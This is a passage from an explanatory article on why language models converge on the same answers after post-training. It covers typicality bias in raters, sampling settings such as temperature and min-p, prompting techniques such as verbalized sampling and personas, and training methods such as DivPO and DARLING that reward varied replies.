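If 60% of raters prefer answer *a*, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. At β = 1, training would reproduce the raters' split, and the model would give *a* 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 58, and the model gives *a* 98% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chakraborty and others, which also found that a single reward function amplified majority preferences to near-total dominance.

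This matters for divisive requests, where a 60–40 split is a real difference of opinion rather than noise. But it explains only why a model would give the majority's favourite answer. If the majority favoured an unusual answer, training would make the model repeat that one.

### When raters prefer the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters usually prefer typical answers. It draws on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that easily processed text seems truer and better. The first commenter on the LessWrong post about scissor statements made a similar guess about raters who aren't thinking hard.

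The theory treats the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

A base model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it gives an answer serves as a measure of how typical that answer is. The number α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for π\* produces an extra factor of π_ref raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref already there:

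$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the starting probabilities determine the outcome. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares of the five probabilities are 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.325. Dividing each square by that total gives the last row of this table.

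| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, or equal rewards | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fourth answer earns 0.2 more, β = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Equal quality, typicality bias with α = β | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For one-word answers, this has the same effect as halving the temperature. The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 33% to 61%, even though raters consider all five equally good.

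Typicality bias could also explain why different models give similar answers. A reward model with random quirks would also narrow a model's answers, but each company's model would probably favour a different one. Raters' shared preference for familiar text pushes all the models towards what is common in ordinary writing. Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly accurate reward model can preserve the bias.

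### How strong is the bias?

To measure α in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang's team needed replies that were equally good but not equally typical. In HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness separately, they found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to calculate the probability of each reply, then tested whether the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

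The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. By these estimates, raters prefer a reply that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival about 59% of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered α to between 0.46 and 0.49.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more helpful and easier to predict than a muddled one, so α probably reflects some real differences in quality.

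The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because α there multiplies the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang's team measured the average per token. For a reply of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is a hundred times smaller. At β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, not 6.7. The bias could still have a noticeable effect, because a difference of one standard deviation in typicality corresponds to about 0.35 in reward, enough to multiply the odds by 33 at that β. A power so close to 1 can have this effect because long replies already differ enormously in total probability. But the data don't show that training squares a model's probabilities. To measure the effect directly, researchers could train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs matched for typicality.

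In a broader check, the team gave five smaller base models 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This check didn't control for quality, and a good base model should give better replies somewhat higher probability. The weakest result, 52% to 56%, came from human comparisons of summaries. Another dataset, labelled by GPT-4 instead of people, had a stronger result of 58% to 60%, so the pattern isn't unique to human raters.

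### Do reward models misjudge unusual answers?

Because human ratings are expensive, reward models and language models acting as judges do much of the scoring. Jiang and colleagues tested how well both agree with people on open-ended requests. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 human comparisons of each of 10 pairs of answers. They then scored the same answers with six reward models, four model judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was the probability the model gave the answer.

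All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang's team worry that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would make training overvalue one of them. In the formula, a mistaken gap of 0.2 between two scores changes the odds by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1.

Part of the drop in agreement is a statistical effect, though. If the average ratings for a group of answers range only from 3.9 to 4.1, the differences mostly depend on which 25 people did the rating, and even an excellent judge's scores would correlate poorly with those averages. A fairer benchmark would be how well half of the human raters' scores predict the other half's on the same answers.

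Lower correlations also don't show whether the errors favour common answers. The study's comparisons establish only that judges and reward models agree less with people on close calls, though Parikh cites it as showing that they prefer the most common answers. In Sui's study, a reward model trained on experts' preferences even gave slightly higher scores to more surprising text.

Model judges have other biases that could narrow answers. Song reports findings that they favour text from their own model family, longer replies and whichever reply comes first. If many developers used judges from the same family, their models could pick up the same habits even if people didn't prefer familiar answers.

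### Favourites that the base model didn't have

Typicality bias can only strengthen a preference that the starting model already has. Many of the one-word answers are consistent with this, because the open base models that Parikh tested already ranked the census's most common answer first in most categories.

"Serendipity" fits less well with the idea that preference training simply sharpens the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave this answer, but supervised fine-tuning made it the most common one. Sharpening should then have increased the word's share, but preference training halved it.

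The theory copes better if we separate two models that the derivation treats as one. The penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, whereas raters' sense of what is typical presumably comes from ordinary text, which the base model represents better. The target is then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Under this version, an answer becomes less common if fine-tuning made it common but it is uncommon in ordinary text. However, one word in one model is little evidence for this version, which also makes the popularity of "serendipity" among commercial models harder to explain.

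*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that the name Elias is uncommon in literature, web text and even post-training data. The stories behind the recurring lighthouse keepers number about 3,053, only about 4% of the 78,958 that Olmo 3 saw during post-training, yet they disproportionately influenced what the model wrote. The model therefore didn't favour the most common kind of story in its training data. Alignment may instead make models prefer the safest examples, a possibility the paper leaves for future work, and a lonely lighthouse keeper is a safer subject than many others. If so, raters would be rewarding harmlessness rather than typicality.

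Human preferences also can't explain narrowing that happens before preference training, and supervised fine-tuning caused the largest shift in all three model series that Parikh followed stage by stage. Preference training doesn't always narrow answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that it slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks in Olmo 3's Think line. Some combinations of model and dataset produce answers more varied than the target, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

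### Narrow examples, chat formats and borrowed text

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers even without any reward, because it teaches the model to reproduce the mix of replies in its examples. If people compare time to a river in 30% of their metaphors for time, but the example replies do so in 80%, the model learns to do it about 80% of the time.

The Think line of Olmo 3, which learned from the replies of just two models, may show this effect. The variety of its answers fell most on questions that allow a range of perspectives, including a 78% drop on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. The loss is easy to miss from the wording alone, because a measure of varied phrasing in its stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the spread of their meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Examples from so few sources could easily teach a model to express similar ideas in varied ways.

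Fixed chat formats are another possible cause. Chat software wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and these markers appear throughout post-training. They could act as a cue for the assistant's usual style, much as "Sure! Happy to help." made a base model choose rivers. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that structured chat templates significantly reduced the variety of meanings and topics in assistants' answers. It compared them only with simpler prompts and relied on automated measures, so it doesn't show whether plots or arguments became more alike.

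The format can't be the whole explanation, since base models favour certain answers too. Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the final answer. When they made Olmo's Think models skip the reasoning, variety hardly changed, apart from a small increase for stories. But in Parikh's census, switching reasoning off made one-word answers noticeably less conventional. The first test measured variety rather than conventionality, and the Think models had no training in answering directly.

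Training on other models' text could explain why rival companies' models give similar answers. Song says developers often take example replies from stronger models, including commercial ones, because this is cheaper than generating and checking new ones. A favourite metaphor can then pass from one company's model to another's. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination from model-written text as possible causes of convergence, but they leave the question open because companies keep their training data secret.

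Preference training can also favour the typical answer because raters choose only between the replies they are shown, and models often write both replies in a pair. If both compare time to a river, the training rewards a river metaphor, even if the rater would have preferred a comparison to a weaver.

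## Can prompts or sampling settings bring out less common answers?

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can reword a request, ask for several answers at once and sometimes change the sampling settings. These methods can work only if less common answers are already likely enough in the model to be useful, as they are for metaphors about time.

### Turning up the temperature

Raising the temperature is the easiest method, and it does widen the range of answers. At a temperature of 0.3, models gave about a fifth of the uses for a rope that people came up with, and at 1.0 they gave about half. At higher settings, answers tend to become nonsensical before they become much more varied. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the shape of the model's probabilities. They fall steeply over the few most likely words, then flatten into a tail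 of many thousands, only some of which could continue a sensible answer. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, and much of it goes to words that couldn't.

The problem grows with the length of the text. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model must choose a word at ten points in a text. At each point, two words are valid, and each word in the ranking is a tenth as probable as the one above it.

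| Temperature | First valid word, second valid word, all invalid words | Texts with no invalid word | Effective number of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 90% | 21 |
| 2 | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 35% | 248 |
| 3.3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 6% | 581 |

There are 1,024 possible valid texts (2^10). At temperature 1, most of the output is valid but has only as much variety as 21 equally common texts. At temperature 3.3, the valid texts are far more varied, but 94% of the output contains an error.

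Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for probabilities that fall geometrically:

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{\text{number of valid answers}}\le e^{-mc}$$

Here m is the number of points with more than one valid word, and c depends on the share of invalid answers the user will tolerate. As that share approaches zero, c approaches ln 2, so each such point at least halves the fraction of valid answers the model effectively uses.

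The proof assumes that a model ranks every valid word above every invalid one, but real models don't. At one point in a story, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took candidate words from as far down as about 80,000th in the ranking, had the model finish the story from each, and used another model to judge whether the result made sense. Valid words were scattered far down the list among invalid ones, so any rule that cuts the list at some rank must lose many valid words or admit many invalid ones. This trade-off got worse over the next two words, and larger models did only slightly better.

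The researchers also tested a simpler request, a random US state, where they knew every valid answer. At each step, they counted the valid next words and kept that many from the top of the model's ranking, without checking which ones were valid. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave perfect validity and variety. The model had ranked the states correctly, but ordinary filters didn't cut off the ranking where the valid states ended. The same method wasn't enough for random digits.

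### Does min-p add variety?

Min-p sampling tries to find that boundary from the model's confidence. It keeps a word only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's:

$$p_i\ge f\cdot\max_j p_j$$

If f is 0.1 and the top word has a probability of 0.44, every word at 0.044 or above stays in. If the top word has a probability of 0.95, the cutoff is 0.095, so no other word qualifies. In theory, this lets users raise the temperature for variety where many words would fit, without getting nonsense where only one does. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and reported that it improved both quality and diversity. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation.

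Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings behind that claim. The original study had left out the scores for sampling with no filter, a third of those it collected. It had also pooled all settings into one test, including a top-p setting of 0.1 that made the rival method look bad. The reanalysis compared min-p with each rival at three temperatures, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 comparisons, but after a correction for the number of tests, only one, for quality at a temperature of 3, remained significant.

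This refutes the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that min-p has no effect. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and the correction is strict for a study with 53 raters. A second human study by Nguyen's team casts more doubt on min-p's practical value. Min-p led only at high temperatures, where it scored worse on both quality and diversity than it did at lower ones. A user who wants good, varied text would do better not to raise the temperature.

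Banayeeanzade and colleagues also compared filters, using the best settings for each that kept at least 80% of answers valid. They measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. Min-p scored 0.29, top-p and no filter both scored 0.25, and a rule that keeps a fixed number of words scored 0.33. Removing only the invalid words from the first two steps raised the score to 0.40, but this requires knowing which words are invalid. The scores varied by 0.11 to 0.15 either way, so the ranking of the ordinary filters is uncertain.

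Jiang and colleagues used min-p to test whether sampling could reduce the sameness they had measured. It barely helped, and they concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler, which may not increase diversity anyway, is weak evidence about other solutions. They also point out that Jiang's team didn't test any change to training.

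Ordinary sampling settings do little to vary the stories that finished assistants write. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried 20 combinations of temperature and top-p on three training stages of Olmo 3 7B. Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature made a clear difference only to the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. At a temperature of 0.2, that version's second story was judged the closer match to its first 99% of the time, compared with 77% at 1.0. Even at 1.0, a human story was rarely the closer one. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues more broadly in its abstract that generation gets stuck in a small region of the model's internal states, so methods that only adjust word probabilities can't reliably free it.

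### Asking for a creative answer

Rewording the request is easy and can be done with any model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time", using the same 12 topics and 15 models as their clustering work, with 50 answers per model.

- The first added the word "creative".
- The second asked for something original and memorable, without clichés.
- The third asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain and offered "bonus points" for originality.
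- The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- The fifth told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five prompts increased the spread of the embeddings. With the poet prompt, the effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's answers and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. Longer answers don't explain this, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

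The number of ideas changed little between prompts. When a language model labelled the main idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt, 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. Neither increase was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.39). Much of the new variety may therefore be in imagery and phrasing.

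That result is weaker evidence against rewording than it looks. The test only counts how many of the 12 topics improved, so at least ten would have to move the same way to reach significance, and eight would give a p-value of 0.39. The labelling model also couldn't assign an idea to 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest prompts, compared with 20% for the plain one. Some of those answers may have had rare ideas and others no clear idea. Among the answers it could label, the prompts reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

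### The usual unusual fruit

Asking for something unusual makes the answers more varied, but most of them are still the same few. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four without the word "unusual". However, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan", and the top three fruits made up 84%. Two users who both ask for an unusual fruit will therefore get the same one at least 31% of the time (0.44² + 0.34²).

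Adding the word "unusual" to a prompt changes the category the model answers from. Durian is a typical answer for unusual fruits, roughly as oak is for trees, because people writing about strange fruit tend to mention it. An instruction to avoid what other models would write has a similar weakness. If every model correctly predicts that the others will choose ketchup, they can all switch to mustard.

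Listing specific answers to avoid works better than a general instruction to avoid clichés, though the model can then start overusing a different answer. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied characters' names in 44,782 stories from 20 models, each story based on five pictograms. With no special instructions, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and it made repetition slightly worse in 13 of the 20 models.

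They then gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The listed names nearly disappeared, but Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock, and a version further trained to avoid overused names repeatedly used Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before, named 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. The names also became less believable. In English stories, the share found in a register of real first names fell from 52% to 20%.

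Mozo Quesada's team call this a balloon effect, in which reducing repetition in one place increases it in another. Even so, by their figures, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%, of which 1.4 percentage points came from new favourites. A ban is a reasonable fix for someone who wants to avoid particular names, such as Elara, and doesn't mind seeing others, such as Hemlock, more often.

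Plots are harder to ban. Thennal D K and Hatzel had groups of models take turns writing stories to the same prompt. Each model saw all of the group's earlier stories and had to write one as different from them as possible. Stories from the same model became somewhat less alike, but model stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones.

Their method could miss a moderate improvement. They tested which of two stories is closer to a third, so model stories could become much less similar and still be closer to each other than to a human story. For this test they also used the least accurate of their three automatic judges, which agreed with human readers 77% of the time. The result shows that negative prompting doesn't make model stories as varied as human ones, but it may still make them somewhat more varied.

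### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks for a set of answers in one reply, with a probability for each. A prompt based on the version that Zhang and colleagues published might read:

> Write five metaphors about time. Beside each one, give the probability that you would write it. Choose only metaphors with a probability below 0.10.

The last sentence is optional and aims at less common answers. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering the limit increased diversity.

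Zhang's team developed the method from their theory of typicality bias. If training has pushed a model towards its most typical reply, "tell me a joke" will tend to produce the same well-worn joke. Asking for several jokes with their probabilities should produce more variety, because the typical reply to that request is a range of jokes, and that range should look more like what the base model learned. As a check, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, while ordinary requests kept returning California and Texas.

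In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary requests for the same total number of answers. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Zhang's team found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

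Part of the gain arises because a model writing its third joke has the first two in its context and can avoid repeating them. A request for five jokes without probabilities has the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues compared the two and found that adding probabilities gave more diversity, but a later test contradicts this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the possible answers to simple questions a model could list, with and without probabilities. This is the share found after 100 answers.

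| | List only | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

(A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.) Probabilities helped in three of the four rows and hurt in one. For GPT-4o, the choice of prompt mattered more than the probabilities. Listing facts is different from writing jokes, so this doesn't overturn the original result. But it suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for many answers.

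Asking a model once for a list of answers produces much more variety than repeating the question. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced two different destinations. A single request for a distribution produced about 35, with an entropy of 3.97 to 4.25 bits, equivalent to 16 to 19 equally common destinations.

Asking a model to estimate the distribution of people's answers can also capture human variety better than asking it the same question repeatedly. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro either answered questions from psychology experiments ten times or estimated how people's answers would be distributed. On text questions, the median distance from the real human distribution was 0.29 for the repeated answers and 0.11 for the estimates. The comparison is biased towards the estimates, because ten answers give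 only a rough distribution even when the model is right, and only the estimates were an attempt to predict other people's answers. It does show that a model can predict that people will disagree and still give the same answer every time.

Lists can also be steered. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, which improved coverage by up to five times on questions with many answers. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of email assistants, asked a model for six wordings of the same request at once, assigned each a different framing from a menu, and kept the usable one whose opening words had appeared least often so far. When asked for one wording at a time, the model had kept reusing a stock opening.

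Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a similar combination for names. The model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. Software picks one set at random with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

Here p̂ is the model's stated probability for the set, s measures how common the set's names have been so far, and λ sets the penalty for common names. If two sets have the same stated probability but s is 0.20 for the first and 0.01 for the second, a λ of 10 makes the second about 6.7 times as likely to be chosen as the first.

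The chance of a repeated name fell by 89% even with λ at zero, when the software ignored past stories. A strict version, which rejects common names wherever it can, reduced the chance by 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%. Placeholders alone didn't achieve this, since Elara was still the top name for 8 of 19 models when the models filled in the placeholders themselves afterwards. The strict version kept most names believable but used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. In a small blind test, readers preferred its names in six of the eight pairs where they had a majority preference, but found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result was statistically significant. The method changes only the names, so stories may still repeat the same plot about a lighthouse keeper.

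### Speaking as a particular person

The usual way to get less common opinions from a model is to give it a persona. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested how much detail a persona needs. Seven models, speaking as 20 different people, answered 100 opinion questions from real chatbot users. The shortest personas were one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." Longer ones added age, race and location, then income, religion and politics, and finally a life story of about 150 words. Another model broke the answers into single opinions, and the main measure was the average distance between the embeddings of those opinions.

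The one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain on most models. Adding age, race and location reduced diversity on three of the seven models, perhaps because the extra details evoke a stereotype. Telling the models to consider diverse perspectives made almost no difference, and the same was true of raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. The occupation increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as assigning a personality trait, the best of the simple alternatives.

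These gains are relative, and the absolute gains are modest. Even giving personas full life stories increased the average distance between opinions by only 13.6% when each persona answered once. Adding more personas worked better than adding detail. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, though about 30% would be missing by chance alone. Asking neutral follow-up questions also brought out new opinions, and a group discussion between personas brought out a largely different set. These results don't show that real teachers hold these opinions, or that the opinions are as common among teachers as they are in the output.

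Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had better results with long life stories. They wanted simulated Democrats and Republicans to misjudge each other as real ones do. Base models generated interviews with invented people by answering a series of open-ended questions from an oral history project. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or lapsed into website code. The team produced about 40,000 interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens each. They gave each invented person a demographic survey, matched them to participants in real studies, and had the base models answer the studies' questions in character.

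The simulated answers were up to 87% closer to the human distribution than those from earlier methods. Distance here measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Both the length and the consistency of the interviews contributed to this improvement.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Yao measured how widely opinions varied and Kang's team measured how well they matched real people. A persona can become more accurate without becoming more unusual. Kang's team also used base models because they found that assistants tend to return to a uniform, cautious voice. That may partly explain why the personas in Nudo and colleagues' study were more partisan than the people they imitated. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can copy the interview format but probably won't get the same gain.

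### What a user can do

The most direct way to get less common answers is to supply specific material, such as a memory, an odd fact or a photograph, which leaves the model fewer details to fill in with its usual choices. In work that Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, 71% of stories written without pictograms were near-duplicates, compared with 38% of those written with them. Showing the pictograms as an image instead of a list of words also reduced repeated names in four of five model families. This evidence is indirect because nobody in these studies brought their own material, but two users who describe different grandmothers will get different stories, even if both stories have the same structure.

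The best-supported step is to ask for a list instead of a single answer. Asking for probabilities as well is worth trying but may not add much. The first item is likely to be the one that everybody gets, so it is better to choose from the list by taste or by rolling a die. It is also better not to leave a random choice to the model. In the example that opens the SimpleStrat presentation, a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

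For repeated work, such as a series of stories, it helps to keep a list of the names, openings and images already used and tell the model to avoid them. The evidence for this is strong for names but thin for everything else. For a range of opinions, the user can open separate conversations in which the model plays people in different occupations, and ask each a follow-up question. This advice rests mainly on Yao's study. The answers are suggestions to check against what real people say, especially if the aim is to find out what a group believes.

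Adding "be creative" to a prompt is harmless, but it will probably change the wording more than the idea. Raising the temperature is the least useful step for most people, because in many current models the setting is fixed or has no effect.

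## Can training make models more varied without making them worse?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute the limits of sampling settings to the model's own probabilities, which developers can change through training. Ordinary preference training hinders variety because it scores each reply on its own, regardless of how often the model has written something similar. Most proposed remedies therefore make the training signal depend on the other replies to the same prompt, so a good reply counts for more if it is also unusual.

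### Preferring the rare good reply

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Usually the model writes several replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is chosen. Its method, DivPO, groups the replies that score close to the best and those that score close to the worst. It then prefers the most unusual of the good replies and rejects the most common of the bad ones.

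Suppose a model writes six metaphors about time, and "close" means within 30% of the range of scores, which is 2.4 points here.

| Metaphor | Score | Ordinary choice | DivPO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 9.0 | preferred | |
| Another river | 8.8 | | |
| Weaver | 8.0 | | preferred |
| Thief | 5.0 | | |
| Clumsy river | 2.0 | | rejected |
| Sandwich | 1.0 | rejected | |

The ordinary pair teaches the model to prefer rivers to sandwiches, which it already did. DivPO's pair teaches it to prefer a weaver to a river, at a cost of one point in quality. Both use the same loss:

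$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making y_w more likely relative to y_l than it was in the starting model.

In one test, models had to invent a random person 10,000 times, giving a first name, a city of birth and a job each time. Variety was the number of different values divided by the number of valid replies, averaged over the three attributes.

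| | Different values | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama after ordinary preference training | 8.5% | 100% |
| Llama after DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

A reward model rated the last two about equally. The abstract gives the gain as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points. The ratio is more than six to one. However, the model was tested on the one prompt it was trained on. The result shows that training can vary the answers to a known request, but a chatbot also has to handle requests it wasn't trained on.

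In the second test, models were given new prompts and listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than those from ordinary preference training, but their quality was 6.4% lower. The abstract calls this an increase in "story diversity". When the original Llama turned the lists into full paragraphs, the gain in different words shrank to 15%.

*DIVE* (2025), a related method, reports from preliminary experiments that variety among the selected examples matters more than variety in the pool they come from. It also discards extreme outliers before selecting examples, because the most unusual replies may just be bad.

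### Weighting the unusual story more heavily

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all the pairs for each prompt instead of picking one, and multiplied each pair's loss by a weight, δ. The weight is the preferred reply's average embedding distance from the other replies to the same prompt, rescaled so that the smallest weight is 0 and the average is 1. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, subtracting 0.2 from each and dividing by the new average, 0.15, gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The model learns four times as much from the last story as from either of the middle two, and nothing from the first.

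Midjourney trained models on human stories from r/WritingPrompts, using upvotes to measure quality. The best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, wrote stories that came close to the human ones in variety of meaning and to GPT-4o's in predicted upvotes. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss of quality.

Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them, and found the new model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's every time. But the human training stories may explain much of this, because even models trained on them without the weights were more varied than GPT-4o. The judges rated the weighted version more varied than ordinary preference training on the same stories by 62% to 26%, but they agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The evidence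 for the weights is therefore weaker than the evidence for varied training data.

A later test raises doubts about quality too. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, retrained Llama with the weighted method on their own selection of Reddit stories. The retrained model's stories were more varied, but only 1.7% counted as complete, compared with 73% of the original model's. Human readers rated the quality of the retrained model's stories at 1.8 out of 5. Chung's team had measured quality mainly with a model that predicts upvotes, which may not penalise a missing ending. The new test shows that the method can fail badly, but it doesn't disprove the original result, because it also used different data and settings.

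### Three rivers and a weaver

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct way to reward variety. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies to each prompt. Training then makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each reply's quality by the share of the other replies that it differs from:

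$$\text{reward}_i=\text{quality}_i\times\frac{\text{number of other replies that differ from reply }i}{n-1}$$

A classifier determines which replies count as different. Suppose four metaphors for time all have a quality of 0.8, but three compare time to a river and one compares it to a weaver.

| Reply | Quality | Share of others it differs from | Reward | Compared with the average of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
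| Each of the three rivers | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| The weaver | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.40 |

If only quality were rewarded, all four replies would earn the average reward and the model would learn nothing from them. The combined reward makes weavers more likely and rivers less likely. If the model later wrote two of each, all four rewards would be equal and training would stop shifting the odds. So the method favours an even mix of equally good ideas, whereas the standard objective leaves their starting odds unchanged.

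The method can favor a different reply even when its quality is much lower. By the same arithmetic, the weaver still outscores the rivers if its quality is only 0.3, because it needs just over a third of theirs. Li's team used groups of eight, in which a lone different reply needs only a seventh of the others' quality. That loss of quality may be acceptable in a metaphor. But as Dhingra points out, variety in the answers to a factual question usually means that some are wrong. If seven replies name Paris as the capital of France and one names Lyon, the reward model has to score Lyon close to zero, or training will reinforce the mistake.

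The method, called DARLING, did well on both variety and quality after training on 10,000 real chatbot requests. The first column below shows how many of ten answers were different on NoveltyBench, and the second shows the win rate against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.3 | 32% |
| 8B, quality reward only | 2.1 | 49% |
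| 8B, DARLING | 5.5 | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 3.0 | 45% |
| 70B, quality reward only | 2.3 | 73% |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.3 | 80% |

Li and colleagues attribute the better quality to exploration, since a model that tries more approaches is more likely to find a good one. In competition mathematics, where software can check the answers, DARLING raised the single-attempt success rate over ordinary GRPO by 3.5 percentage points for a small model and 1.9 for a larger one. It raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

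Two details make DARLING's chat results less impressive. First, DARLING also drops a step in GRPO that divides the rewards by their spread. For the 8B model, dropping that step alone raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, which is more than half of the total gain. It hardly affected variety (2.1 to 2.3), so most of the gain in variety came from the difference reward. Second, the classifier that provided this reward was trained on the same human judgements as the benchmark's classifier. A model could score well on NoveltyBench partly by learning what that kind of classifier labels as different.

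The printed examples are still convincing. When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The retrained model suggested Bellroy twice, and Fossil and Coach once each.

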